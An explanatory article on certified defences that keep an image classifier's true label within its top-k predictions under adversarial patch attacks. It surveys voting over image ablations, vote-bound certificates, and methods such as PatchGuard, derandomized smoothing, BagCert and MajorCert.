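# Certified recovery against adversarial patch attacks: guaranteeing the true label within the top k predictions

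## Patch attacks, ranked predictions and what a certificate promises

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that labels a picture from a fixed list, such as "banana", "stop sign" or "marmot". An adversarial patch is a small printed or digital image designed to make the classifier choose a wrong label when the patch is in view. Certified recovery defences come with a mathematical proof that, for certain images, no patch up to a stated size can stop the defended classifier from predicting the right label. Most work on certified recovery concerns the classifier's single best guess. A smaller body of work aims to prove that the right label stays among the k highest-ranked guesses, a weaker guarantee that can hold for many more images.

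### The attack

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. VGG16, a widely used classifier, labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a printed sticker on the table, and the network labelled the new photo "toaster" with 99% confidence.

To make such a sticker, the attacker pastes a trial patch onto many training photos at random positions, sizes and angles, and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the average probability of "toaster". Averaging over many scenes makes the patch work on scenes the attacker has never seen. A training photo may contain several objects but has only one label. Brown and colleagues think the network therefore has to find the most salient object, and that the attack works because the patch is more salient than real objects. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in as a control,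 was far less effective.

Earlier research on fooling classifiers mostly dealt with changes to every pixel that were too faint for a person to see. Making those changes requires access to the digital image before it reaches the network, whereas a patch can be printed and placed in the camera's view. The patch is plainly visible, but many systems run with nobody looking at their inputs. Patches also work against more recent systems that aren't classifiers. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that an 18 cm printed patch in the workspace cut a robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

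### What the attacker may do

A proof needs an exact statement of the attacker's powers. The usual one, which Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) set out in *PatchGuard*, grants a single contiguous patch region, normally a square. Write x for the original image and P for a grid of the same size, with ones inside the patch region and zeros outside it. The attacker can produce any image in the set

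A(x) = { (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ x″ : P in R, x″ any image }

Here ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and R is the set of all patch regions the attacker may choose. The first term leaves x unchanged outside the chosen region, and the second fills the region with any values the attacker chooses.

The region can lie anywhere, including on top of the object in the picture. The defender knows an upper limit on the region's size but not its location. The attacker may know everything about the defence, including the network's weights. Since the attacker need not change every pixel in the square, a proof against square patches also covers a sticker of any shape that fits inside the square. A(x) also includes x itself, because the attacker may leave the region unchanged.

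The set is far too large to search. In a 224×224-pixel image, a common size in this field, a 32×32-pixel square covers 2% of the area and fits in 37,249 positions. With three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value, the number of ways to fill the square at each position has roughly 7,400 digits.

### Ranked predictions and the attacker's goal

A classifier scores every label, so it can return a ranked list instead of a single answer. Its top-k prediction is the first k labels on that list. Many products show users such a list and let them make the final choice. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CostCert, which certifies top-k predictions by working out the least an attacker must do to displace the true label. The paper's motivating example is shopping apps that search by photo. A shopper who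 photographs a product can still find it if the app ranks it second or third. If it drops off the list, the shopper may buy something else, perhaps a counterfeit. The paper also mentions apps that identify medicinal herbs, where the unwanted entry could be a toxic plant.

The shopping example is based on a real attack. In *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) took 80 photos of four products from varying angles and distances. Photo search on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao ranked the right label first for every photo, and photo search on its rival JD did so for 95%. With printed patches stuck on the products, these rates fell to 56.25% and 55%. Milk was labeled "decorations" and a plastic cup was labeled "aluminum foil".

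Digital tests by Liu and colleagues, on 200 grocery categories, show why a short list might help. Against ResNet-101, a network they had not used to make the patch, the true label stayed first for 22% of images and in the top five for 60%. This result is only suggestive, because they trained the patch to push the true label out of first place. An attacker who wanted the label off the list altogether would train for that instead.

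An attack on top-k predictions here means an attack with that second aim. Let y₀ be the true label and gᵏ(x) the first k labels that the classifier g returns for x. The attacker looks for some x′ in A(x) such that y₀ is not in gᵏ(x′). With k = 1, this is the ordinary untargeted attack, which succeeds if any wrong label ranks first. With k = 5, the attacker must use a single patch to get five wrong labels ranked above the true one. Since the attack aims only to push the true label out of the top k, a defence that defeats it keeps that label in the top k but may still let a wrong one rank first.

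### Why researchers turned to proofs

The first defences tried to find the patch and neutralise it. Digital Watermarking (2018) masked dense areas of pixels to which the network's error was unusually sensitive. Local Gradient Smoothing (2019) damped areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to in adversarial patches. Both worked well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

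Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, then tested attackers who took the defence into account. When optimising a patch against Local Gradient Smoothing, they included the smoothing step in the calculation. Digital Watermarking has a step with no useful gradient, so they treated that step as if it left the image unchanged when calculating how to improve the patch. They used ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and placed patches only in the corners of the image. The patches were 42 pixels wide and covered about 2% of the image. Accuracy under attack fell from 78% to 14% for Local Gradient Smoothing and from 56% to 13% for Digital Watermarking.

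Accuracy against any particular attack is an upper bound on accuracy against the best attack, and nobody knows how loose that bound is until someone finds a better attack. A defender therefore needs a statement that holds for every image in A(x). The survey *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) identifies this "for all" requirement as the biggest challenge. A proof gives a lower bound on accuracy that holds against any later attack within the same rules.

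Chiang and colleagues also built the first certified defence against patches, using a technique called interval bound propagation. It works as follows:

1. Fix one position of the patch region. Each pixel inside it could take any value from 0 to 1, so give it the interval [0, 1]. Each pixel outside has a known value.
2. Push the intervals through the network layer by layer. If a layer computes Wz + b, and its inputs have interval centres c and half-widths r, its outputs have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r. A unit that computes 2p − q, with p in [0, 1] and q = 0.4, gets the interval [−0.4, 1.6].
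3. At the last layer, check that the lowest possible score of the true label is no lower than the highest possible score of any other label.
4. Repeat for every position. The image earns a certificate only if all positions pass.

The proof is sound, but the intervals are generally wider than the range of values an attacker can reach. Training therefore has to keep the network's intervals narrow, which lowers its accuracy. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the method certified 91.6% of images against a 2 × 2 pixel patch. On CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, the best network certified 30.3% against a 5 × 5 patch and classified only 47.8% correctly with no attack. Checking one CIFAR-10 picture against that patch takes 784 passes, one per position. Training the larger network on all positions would have taken almost 15 days, so Chiang and colleagues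 trained it on a sample of positions. They judged the method "unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

Research soon moved away from interval bounds. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) counted a classifier's votes over many partial views of the image. Their method certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against the same 5 × 5 patch, with 83.8% accuracy when there was no attack. It also certified 13.9% of ImageNet images against a 42 × 42 patch, a benchmark with no earlier result from interval bounds. Of the 17 certified defences in the 2023 survey by Xiang and colleagues, only the first uses interval bounds.

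### Recovery and detection

Certified defences make one of two promises about an image x. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, define them side by side:

- Certified recovery: for every x′ in A(x), the defended classifier returns the same label as for x.
- Certified detection: for every x′ in A(x), if the label differs from the one for x, the system raises a warning.

Detection is a weaker guarantee than recovery because the system doesn't have to identify the right label. After a warning, it can discard the image or defer to a fallback, such as a human or another sensor. According to the 2023 survey, detection does not stop an attacker from forcing constant alerts. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants to disable the system. For example, a car that discards every image containing a certain sticker effectively has no camera while the sticker is in view.

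One argument for settling for detection is that recovery is sometimes impossible because the patch hides the part of the object that matters. *PatchCensor* (2021), which presents a detection method, makes this objection. It is true, but a sound recovery method will not certify such an image, so the objection limits how many images can be certified without making the certificates less valid.

For ranked predictions, an image x with true label y₀ has a recovery guarantee, and is called k-certified, if y₀ is in gᵏ(x′) for every x′ in A(x). Since x belongs to A(x), the true label must also be in the top k when there is no attack. If an image is 1-certified, its true label stays in first place. A k-certified image is also certified for every larger k, so the smallest certified k summarizes what a method can prove about the image. On ImageNet, a value of 1,000 guarantees nothing, because every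 label is in the top 1,000.

### Counting clean and certified accuracy

Two percentages describe how a defence performs on a test set for a chosen k. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images whose true label is in the top k. Certified accuracy is the share that meet this condition and are also k-certified against a chosen patch size. Both require images with known true labels. This is one reason why existing recovery methods mostly issue their guarantees before deployment and for clean images, a pattern that Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *MRCert*. However, an image that reaches a working system may already carry a patch.

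Take an invented test set of ten images, with 1,000 possible labels and one fixed patch size.

| Image | Rank of true label, no attack | Smallest certified k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 40 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 12 | 1,000 |

For k = 1, seven images have the true label in first place and three have a certificate, so clean accuracy is 70% and certified accuracy 30%. For k = 3, clean accuracy rises to 90% with the addition of images 8 and 9, and certified accuracy rises to 60% with the addition of images 4, 5 and 8. For k = 5, clean accuracy stays at 90% and certified accuracy rises to 70%.

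The classifier gets image 8 wrong even without a patch, so the image can never be 1-certified, though it has a useful certificate for k = 3. For the same reason, certified accuracy at any k cannot exceed clean accuracy at that k. The classifier gets image 7 right, but the method can only guarantee that the true label stays in the top 40 under attack. This does not show that a successful attack exists, since a sharper method might prove a stronger guarantee for the same image and classifier.

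Clean and certified accuracy are both measured over the whole test set. For k = 1 and a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchGuard's published ImageNet figures are 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy, so it certifies a little under half of the images it gets right. Each image either has a proof or lacks one, so certified accuracy is the share of images with a proof, not the chance that a given image will survive an attack.

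A certificate applies to one image, one patch size and one k, so even a second photo of the same object needs its own check. The 2025 CostCert paper by Zhou and colleagues reports the smallest certified k for an ImageNet photo of a marmot, 224 pixels square, as the permitted patch grows. Against a 16-pixel square patch, the smallest certified k is 1, so the correct label provably stays in first place. At 48 pixels it is 4, and at 80 pixels, about an eighth of the picture, it is 11. The 48-pixel certificate also covers smaller patches, since they fit inside the larger square, but it does not cover a 49-pixel patch.

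## How voting over partial views limits what a patch can change

Voting-based defences classify many partial views of the image, which avoids searching through possible patches. Many of these views leave out the patch region, so the patch cannot affect them. The defender then only needs to know how many views a single patch can overlap.

### From one photo to a ranked list

Most voting defences follow derandomized smoothing, the method that Levine and Feizi published in 2020. For an ImageNet photo of 224 × 224 pixels and vertical strips 19 pixels wide, it works as follows:

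1. Make 224 copies of the photo. In each copy, keep one strip of 19 neighbouring pixel columns and hide everything else. The strip starts at column 0 in the first copy, at column 1 in the second, and so on. Each of these copies is an ablation.
2. Run one neural network, the base classifier, on every ablation. The label it gives to an ablation counts as one vote.
3. Add up the votes for each label.
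4. Rank the labels by their votes.

Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks, where each ablation keeps one s × s square, and horizontal strips, which certified fewer MNIST digits than vertical strips. In some of their experiments, the base classifier could abstain or vote for several labels, but the argument is easiest to follow with one vote per ablation.

The base classifier has to recognise an object from a small part of a photo, so researchers usually train it on ablations. Levine and Feizi also gave each pixel extra colour channels so that the network could distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one.

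With 224 votes and 1,000 labels, at least 776 labels get no votes, and a tie-breaking rule decides their order. A label can therefore rank high with only a few votes. If 218 ablations vote "beaver" and three vote "marmot", "marmot" comes second or third, but an attacker who controls a few dozen votes could push it far down the list.

The proof requires only that the base classifier always give the same label to the same pixels. If a strip misses the patch region, its ablation is identical with and without the patch, so its vote cannot change. If the strip overlaps the region, the proof assumes the worst case, in which the attacker chooses its vote. The certificates are therefore valid regardless of how the network works or how good it is, though a poor base classifier will yield few of them.

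The CostCert paper illustrates this with a picture of a panda and five ablations, four of which vote "panda" and one "cat". A patch on the right touches one "panda" ablation and the "cat" ablation, leaving three "panda" votes that the attacker cannot change. A patch on the left touches two "panda" ablations and leaves only two such votes. The votes for a label that the attacker cannot change are its clean votes, and their number depends on where the patch is.

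### Counting the ablations a patch can touch

The attack budget Δ is the largest number of ablations that any one patch region can touch. For vertical strips, Δ is the number of starting positions at which a strip can overlap the patch region.

Suppose the patch region is m pixels wide and covers pixel columns i to i + m − 1. A strip of width s that starts at column x covers columns x to x + s − 1. The two overlap if the strip starts no later than the last column of the patch and ends no earlier than the first:

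x ≤ i + m − 1 and x + s − 1 ≥ i

So x can be any whole number from i − s + 1 to i + m − 1. The number of such values is

Δ = (i + m − 1) − (i − s + 1) + 1 = m + s − 1

The position i cancels out, so a patch touches the same number of strips wherever it is.

For ImageNet photos and strips of width 19, a 32 × 32-pixel patch touches Δ = 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 strips. The patch covers 2% of the photo but can change 22% of the votes, because every strip runs the photo's full height. Each vote that moves from the true label to a rival narrows the gap between them by two, so the simplest test for first place requires a lead of more than 2Δ = 100 votes.

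A 96-pixel patch touches 96 + 19 − 1 = 114 of the 224 strips, so the method cannot certify first place for any photo. Even if all 224 ablations vote for the true label, the proof has to assume that an attacker could switch 114 of those votes to a single rival, leaving the true label with only 110.

Strips that start near the right edge of the photo wrap around to the left edge. For example, the strip that starts at column 220 keeps columns 220 to 223 and 0 to 14. This happens to 18 of the 224 strips. In these cases the base classifier gets two slivers from opposite sides of the photo, but a patch of a given width touches the same number of strips wherever it is. A patch on columns 0 to 31 touches the 32 strips that start inside it and the 18 that wrap around, again 50 in all. Without wrap-around there would be only 206 strips, and each outermost pixel column would appear in just one of them.

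A block overlaps the patch only if it does so both horizontally and vertically. That leaves m + s − 1 possible starting columns and as many starting rows, so

Δ = (m + s − 1)²

The total number of ablations grows too, from w strips to w × h blocks in an image w pixels wide and h pixels high. On CIFAR-10, with 5 × 5 patches, the best strip width was 4 and the best block size was 12 × 12. With either setting, a patch can affect a quarter of the votes (8 of 32 strips or 256 of 1,024 blocks). Strips certified 57.4% of images and blocks certified 56.1%, but blocks took about 28 times as long to run. An ImageNet photo would need 50,176 blocks. Later researchers have mostly used strips.

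### Checking every ablation instead of sampling

The word "derandomized" refers to an older defence, also by Levine and Feizi, against attackers who may change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. That defence keeps a random scatter of pixels and hides the rest. On MNIST it worked best with 45 of the 784 pixels, which can be chosen in about 4 × 10⁷³ ways. That is too many to classify, so the defender classifies a random sample and estimates how often each label would win. Because the estimate can be off by chance, the certificate holds only with a stated level of confidence, which was 95% in their tests.

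A CIFAR-10 picture has only 32 vertical strips, and an ImageNet photo has 224. The defender can classify all of them and count the votes exactly, so the guarantee is certain within the stated attack rules. This also takes only 32 runs of the base classifier per CIFAR-10 picture, instead of 10,000 to 100,000.

Results on CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches suggest that the shape of the views matters more than counting every view instead of a random sample. Scattered pixels certified at most 13.3% of images, randomly sampled strips 50.4%, and a full count of strips 57.4%. Scattered pixels do worse because a patch is more likely to hit at least one of them. In an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, four random pixels overlap the patch 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a 2 × 2 block.

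The seven-point gain from the full count comes only partly from avoiding sampling error. The sampling method estimates only the leading label's share and assumes that all other votes go to a single rival. A full count gives the runner-up's actual votes, which are often far fewer.

### Choosing the strip width

A wider strip contains more of the object, so the base classifier labels it correctly more often. But each extra pixel of width also adds one strip to the attack budget. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches. These are their figures for one vote per ablation:

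| Strip width (pixels) | Strips touched, of 32 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 72.3% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 83.7% | 57.4% |
| 8 | 12 | 90.3% | 53.0% |
| 11 | 15 | 92.2% | 45.9% |

Clean accuracy rises with each row of the table, but certified accuracy peaks at a width of 4. At a width of 11, an image can be certified for first place only if at least 31 of its 32 votes go to the true label. Almost half the images still meet this threshold, which shows that the strips often agree on easy images.

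The best width hardly changed when Levine and Feizi varied the patch size, so a defender can train one network and use it to certify predictions against patches of many sizes.

### Networks with small receptive fields

The defender can also limit a patch's influence without cutting up the image. A convolutional network, the standard type of image classifier before 2020, computes a grid of local outputs and averages them into a final score for each label. Each local output's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, receptive fields are 483 pixels square, which is larger than the input photo, so a small patch can affect most local outputs. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of each ImageNet photo, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the photos.

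Receptive fields grow from layer to layer. In one dimension, if two successive layers each combine three neighbouring cells, each output depends on five input cells. If one of those layers handles each cell separately, each output depends on three. BagNet limits this growth in ResNet-50 by replacing some of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, and its versions have receptive fields 33, 17 or 9 pixels square. Its designers wanted a network whose decisions people could interpret, and security researchers adopted it later.

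Affected outputs can be counted the same way as affected strips. If receptive fields are r pixels wide and start t pixels apart, an m-pixel patch affects at most (m + r − 1)/t outputs along each side of the grid, rounded up. On an ImageNet photo, BagNet-17 has a 26 × 26 grid of outputs, with receptive fields 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart. A 32-pixel patch therefore affects at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 outputs, or about 5%.

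Limiting the number of outputs is not enough, because a local output is a score with no upper limit. An attacker who controls a few of them can make them so large that they dominate the average. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Clipped BagNet*, dealt with this by passing each local score u through the function

tanh(0.05u − 1)

which always lies between −1 and 1. A raw score of 20 becomes 0, a score of 60 becomes 0.96, and a score of 1,000 is still no more than 1. At each affected position, the attacker can at best push the true label's score down to −1 and a rival's up to 1, a difference of 2. With n affected positions, the true label is safe in first place if it leads every rival by more than 2n over the remaining positions. A clipped score thus works like a vote that can take fractional values.

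BagNet's main advantage is speed, since a single pass through the network produces all the local outputs. Xiang and colleagues timed BagNet-17 at 12 milliseconds per image, about the same as ResNet-50, against 388 milliseconds for derandomized smoothing with strips. But clipping alone gave weak guarantees. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of each image, Clipped BagNet certified 7.1% of images, compared with 14.0% for derandomized smoothing. Xiang and colleagues attribute Clipped BagNet's low result to the clipped scores that the attacker still adds to the total and to training that didn't account for the certificate. PatchGuard, which also uses BagNet, certified 26.0% by leaving out the most suspicious group of neighbouring outputs for each label and accounting for the certificate during training.

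Receptive field size involves the same trade-off as strip width. On ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 82.8% of images with 9-pixel fields, 86.7% with 17-pixel fields and 86.0% with 33-pixel fields, while clean accuracy rose from 91.8% to 96.3%.

### Vision transformers as base classifiers

The largest improvement in voting defences came from a new base classifier. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) kept Levine and Feizi's strips and certificate but replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into square tiles, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer then updates every token using information from all the others.

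The table gives their ImageNet results for strips of width 19 and a 32-pixel patch. WRN-101-2 is a large convolutional network. ViT-S and ViT-B are small and medium-sized vision transformers.

| Base classifier | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (top 1) | Seconds per 1,024 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
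| WRN-101-2 | 126 million | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |

ViT-B's certified accuracy is more than double ResNet-50's, but ViT-B is also more than three times as large. ViT-S is a fairer match for ResNet-50, and its certified accuracy is 13 points higher. Strip width explains part of that gap. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 on strips of width 37, its certified accuracy rose to 27%, still about 6 points below the best result for ViT-S.

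Voting also lowered clean accuracy less for the transformer than for ResNet-50. ViT-B's accuracy fell 12 points, from 81.7% as an ordinary classifier to 69.3% with voting, while ResNet-50's fell 25 points.

Widening the strips from 19 to 37 pixels at test time further raised ViT-B's clean accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.2%. Certified accuracy stayed at 38%, even though the attack budget grew from 50 to 68. Salman and colleagues contrast this with the steep trade-off on CIFAR-10. The difference may be partly due to scale. Strips of 19 to 37 pixels in a 224-pixel photo correspond to about 3 to 5 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, and Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy also hardly changed over that range.

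The speed comes from dropping tokens. A 224-pixel photo has 14 × 14 = 196 tiles, and a 19-pixel strip usually overlaps two columns of tiles, or 28 in all, leaving the other 168 completely hidden. Salman and colleagues label every token with its position in the photo, then discard the tokens of hidden tiles and run the network on the rest. Because the remaining tokens keep their positions, accuracy on ablations barely changes. A convolutional network has to process the hidden pixels too.

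Dropping tokens reduces the running time roughly in proportion to the number of tiles. An ordinary ViT-B takes 0.95 seconds for 1,024 photos, so 224 full passes would take about 213 seconds. With only 28 of the 196 tiles kept, a seventh of the total, the measured time is 31.5 seconds, roughly a seventh of the estimate for full passes. This is still 47 times slower than an ordinary ResNet-50, but using only every tenth strip cuts the time to 3.2 seconds and lowers accuracy slightly.

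Faster processing also allowed Salman and colleagues to test blocks on ImageNet. A 32-pixel patch can affect 11,236 of the 50,176 votes from blocks 75 pixels wide, or 22%, the same share as with strips 19 pixels wide. Each block also shows the network more pixels than a strip does. Even so, certified accuracy on ViT-B was up to 5 percentage points lower with blocks than with strips, and it remained lower when all 50,176 blocks were used.

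### Base classifiers since 2022

Salman and colleagues expected transformers to do well because they can focus on the visible part of an ablation from the first layer. In their 2022 paper *ViP*, Li, Zhang and Xie considered the reason for the improvement still unclear and looked at training instead. They started from a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained to fill in photos with most of their tiles missing. That task resembles labelling an ablation, where most of the photo is also missing.

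Starting from a model pretrained on incomplete photos raised ViT-B's certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches from 38.3% to 40.3%, with the same strips and the same amount of further training. Doubling the further training raised it to 41.4%. Increasing the model size helped more than the pretraining did, with a larger transformer reaching 45.4% using only every fifth strip.

Certified accuracy for networks of ViT-B's size has changed little since then. *MRCert*, published by Zhou and colleagues in October 2026, compares three voting defences on ImageNet with 32-pixel patches. The smoothed transformer of 2021 certifies 38.3% of images, ViP 41.4%, and a voting defence from the 2024 CrossCert paper 41.2%. The last combines the two ways of limiting a patch's reach by using a vision transformer with small receptive fields. Zhou and colleagues' CostCert keeps a standard ViT-B with 16-pixel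 tiles and changes how the defender analyses the votes.

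## Certifying the first-ranked label by comparing vote bounds

A defender can use the vote counts and the attack budget Δ to calculate how far a patch could move each label's count. The true label provably stays first if its lowest possible count exceeds every rival's highest possible count. Checking this one rival at a time is called pairwise comparison. Voting defences that certify the first-ranked label all rely on it, but they differ in how tightly they bound the counts and how they turn votes into a label.

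### A lead of twice the attack budget

Let v(y) be the number of votes for label y on the unattacked image. A patch touches at most Δ ablations, and each ablation casts one vote, so no label's count can rise or fall by more than Δ. Under any allowed patch, the true label y₀ therefore keeps at least v(y₀) − Δ votes, and a rival y gets at most v(y) + Δ. The true label stays ahead if

v(y₀) − Δ > v(y) + Δ, which is the same as v(y₀) > v(y) + 2Δ

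The budget counts twice because the patch can move a vote from the true label to a rival in each ablation it touches, narrowing the gap between them by two. The defender only has to check the runner-up, since no other rival has more votes.

In the earlier ImageNet example, where Δ is 50, the true label needs 163 of the 224 votes if all the others go to one rival. If no rival has more than 10 votes, 111 are enough.

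A voting rule also has to settle ties. Levine and Feizi give a tie to the label with the smaller index, meaning its position in the fixed list of labels. Their theorem guarantees first place if

v(y₀) ≥ max [ v(y) + 1(y₀ > y) ] + 2Δ

The maximum runs over all rivals y, and 1(y₀ > y) equals 1 if the true label has the larger index and 0 otherwise. Suppose label 3 is the true label and has 150 votes, label 7 has 50, and Δ is 50. The worst patch produces a tie at 100 votes each, which label 3 wins, so a lead of exactly 2Δ is enough. If label 7 were the true label with 150 votes, it would lose the same tie and would need one more vote. (The printed proof names the wrong winner of the tie in one of its two cases, but the theorem is correct.)

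Defences built on vision transformers kept this rule. Salman and colleagues use the strict version without the index term, which can differ from the other version only for an image whose lead is exactly 2Δ. *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022) also certifies by the margin between the top two labels. Usefully, a single vote count covers many patch sizes. An ImageNet photo with a lead of 150 votes is certified for every Δ up to 74. With 19-pixel strips, this covers every square patch up to 56 pixels wide.

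### Checking each patch region in turn

The 2Δ rule assumes that every ablation the patch touches had voted for the true label. The defender can see how each ablation voted, so this assumption is often needlessly pessimistic. A tighter test checks each possible patch region separately.

For a given region, let a(y) be the clean votes of label y and let t be the number of ablations that the region touches. In the worst case, the true label keeps only its clean votes, and a rival gets its own clean votes plus all t touched ones. The image has a certificate for first place if, for every region and every rival y,

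a(y₀) > a(y) + t

To compare this with the 2Δ rule, let b(y) be the votes that label y gets from the touched ablations before any attack, so that v(y) = a(y) + b(y). The condition then becomes

v(y₀) − v(y) > t + b(y₀) − b(y)

The right-hand side is the lead that the true label needs. Each touched ablation adds 2 to it if it had voted for the true label, 1 if it had voted for some third label, and 0 if it had already voted for the rival, since the attacker gains nothing by changing that vote. The 2Δ rule adds 2 for every touched ablation, so any image that passes it also passes the regional check, but the reverse is not always true.

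Xiang and colleagues give a small example in the appendix to *PatchGuard*. Eleven ablations in a row vote as follows, where C is the correct label and W a wrong one:

C C W C C W C C W C C

The patch can change any three neighbouring votes. The correct label, C, leads W by 8 votes to 3. This lead of 5 is less than 2 × 3 = 6, so the image fails the 2Δ rule. But exactly one of any three neighbouring votes in this row is already for W, so the patch can switch at most two votes from C to W, and C still wins by 6 votes to 5 in the worst case.

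The order of the votes matters. If the same eleven votes came in the order W W W C C C C C C C C, a patch over three of the Cs could leave C with 5 votes and W with 6, so the attack would succeed. Both rows have the same totals, so a sound rule that uses only totals has to reject both.

The regional check needs no extra runs of the base classifier. With vertical strips, only the horizontal position of the patch matters, and a 32-pixel patch has 193 horizontal positions in an ImageNet photo. When the patch moves one pixel to the right, it touches one new strip and leaves one old strip, so the defender can update the counts by changing two votes.

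In *Efficient Certified Defenses against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) applied both checks to the same trained networks from their BagCert defence. The sharper, regional check raised certified accuracy by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches, and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet with 32 × 32 patches. Clean accuracy stayed the same because the choice of check does not affect the predictions.

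Vision transformers have made a larger difference. Under the 2Δ rule, Salman and colleagues certified 38.3% with ViT-B, about twice BagCert's 18.9%. In the CostCert paper, Zhou and colleagues report 41.0% for ViT-B with the sharper regional check. They trained their network separately, and its clean accuracy is one percentage point higher, so the check may not explain the whole gain.

### Why the regional check is exact for first place

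If an image fails the regional check, then a(y₀) ≤ a(y) + t for some region and some rival y. An attacker who can choose the votes of all the touched ablations can give them all to y, which then has a(y) + t votes and ties or beats the true label's a(y₀). If the image passes the check, no reassignment of the touched votes can let any rival tie or beat the true label.

The check therefore certifies exactly those images whose true label stays strictly ahead however the attacker relabels the touched ablations. If the defender adds Levine and Feizi's index term, the check is also exact when ties go to the smaller index. Comparing rivals one at a time is enough here because the attacker needs only one rival to overtake the true label and can give it all the touched votes. When k is greater than one, the attacker has to divide those votes among several rivals, so pairwise comparison is no longer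 exact.

A real attacker, though, chooses pixels and can't set the votes directly. Neighbouring strips contain many of the same patch pixels, and the outermost touched strips contain only a single column of the patch. There may be no patch that makes all 50 strips vote for the same wrong label, so an image that fails the check could still be safe. Metzen and Yatsura suggest that interval bound propagation might narrow the range of outputs an attacker can reach. Their own bounds don't use the network's weights, so computing them takes no further passes through the network.

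Comparing vote bounds certifies the first-ranked label for as many images as possible when the base classifier is fixed, the votes are simply counted, and the analysis assumes that the attacker can relabel touched ablations freely. Certifying more images requires a base classifier that gives better votes or a different way of combining them. BagCert trains the network to be easier to certify, while MajorCert and PatchGuard change how votes are combined into a label.

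### BagCert

BagCert uses a convolutional network with small receptive fields, similar to BagNet. At each position, the network scores every label and converts each score to 1 if it is zero or more and to 0 if it is negative. A position can therefore vote for several labels or for none. The defence then adds up each label's votes over all positions.

The positions that a rectangular patch affects also form a rectangle, which makes the regional check fast. The defender builds a table in which each entry holds the sum of all votes above and to the left of it, then finds the sum over any rectangle by adding two entries and subtracting two others. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 43 seconds on one graphics processor. Derandomized smoothing took 788 seconds with blocks and 28 seconds with vertical strips.

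The training objective comes from the 2Δ rule. Suppose the true label leads its closest rival by L votes. The rule then certifies the image against any patch that affects fewer than L/2 positions. Metzen and Yatsura don't fix a patch size in advance. They treat every number of affected positions from 0 to some maximum R as equally likely, and the loss is the share of those sizes that the network fails to certify:

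loss = 1 − min(L, 2R) / 2R

With R = 100 and a lead of 120 votes, the image is safe against sizes up to 60, so the loss is 0.4. The loss reaches zero at a lead of 200, and a larger lead does not reduce it further. Training follows the slope of the loss, but the step that turns scores into 0 or 1 is flat almost everywhere. Metzen and Yatsura therefore replace that step with a smooth S-shaped curve when computing the slopes.

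On CIFAR-10, BagCert's best network reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches. The same network certified at least 40% of pictures against rectangular patches with an area of 24 pixels, whatever their proportions. Certified accuracy with vertical strips fell to almost zero against patches 24 pixels wide and one pixel high, which touch 27 of the 32 strips when each strip is 4 pixels wide. On ImageNet, BagCert's certified accuracy was 22.9%, below PatchGuard's published 26.0%.

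### MajorCert

*A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes MajorCert, which uses three base classifiers, one trained on horizontal strips, one on vertical strips and one on square blocks. Each classifier's votes produce a winning label, and MajorCert outputs the label that wins most often among the three.

To certify an image, the defender takes each patch region in turn:

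1. For each of the three votes, list the current winner and every label that could replace it under the regional bounds.
2. Form every combination that takes one label from each list.
3. Check that the original final label still wins in every combination.

Suppose all three votes favour label 2. A patch in one region could switch the horizontal-strip vote to label 1 and the block vote to label 3, but could not change the vertical-strip vote. This gives four possible combinations of winners. Label 2 wins at least two of the three votes in three of them. In the fourth, the winners are labels 1, 2 and 3, and the tie goes to label 1 because it has the smallest index, so the image gets no certificate.

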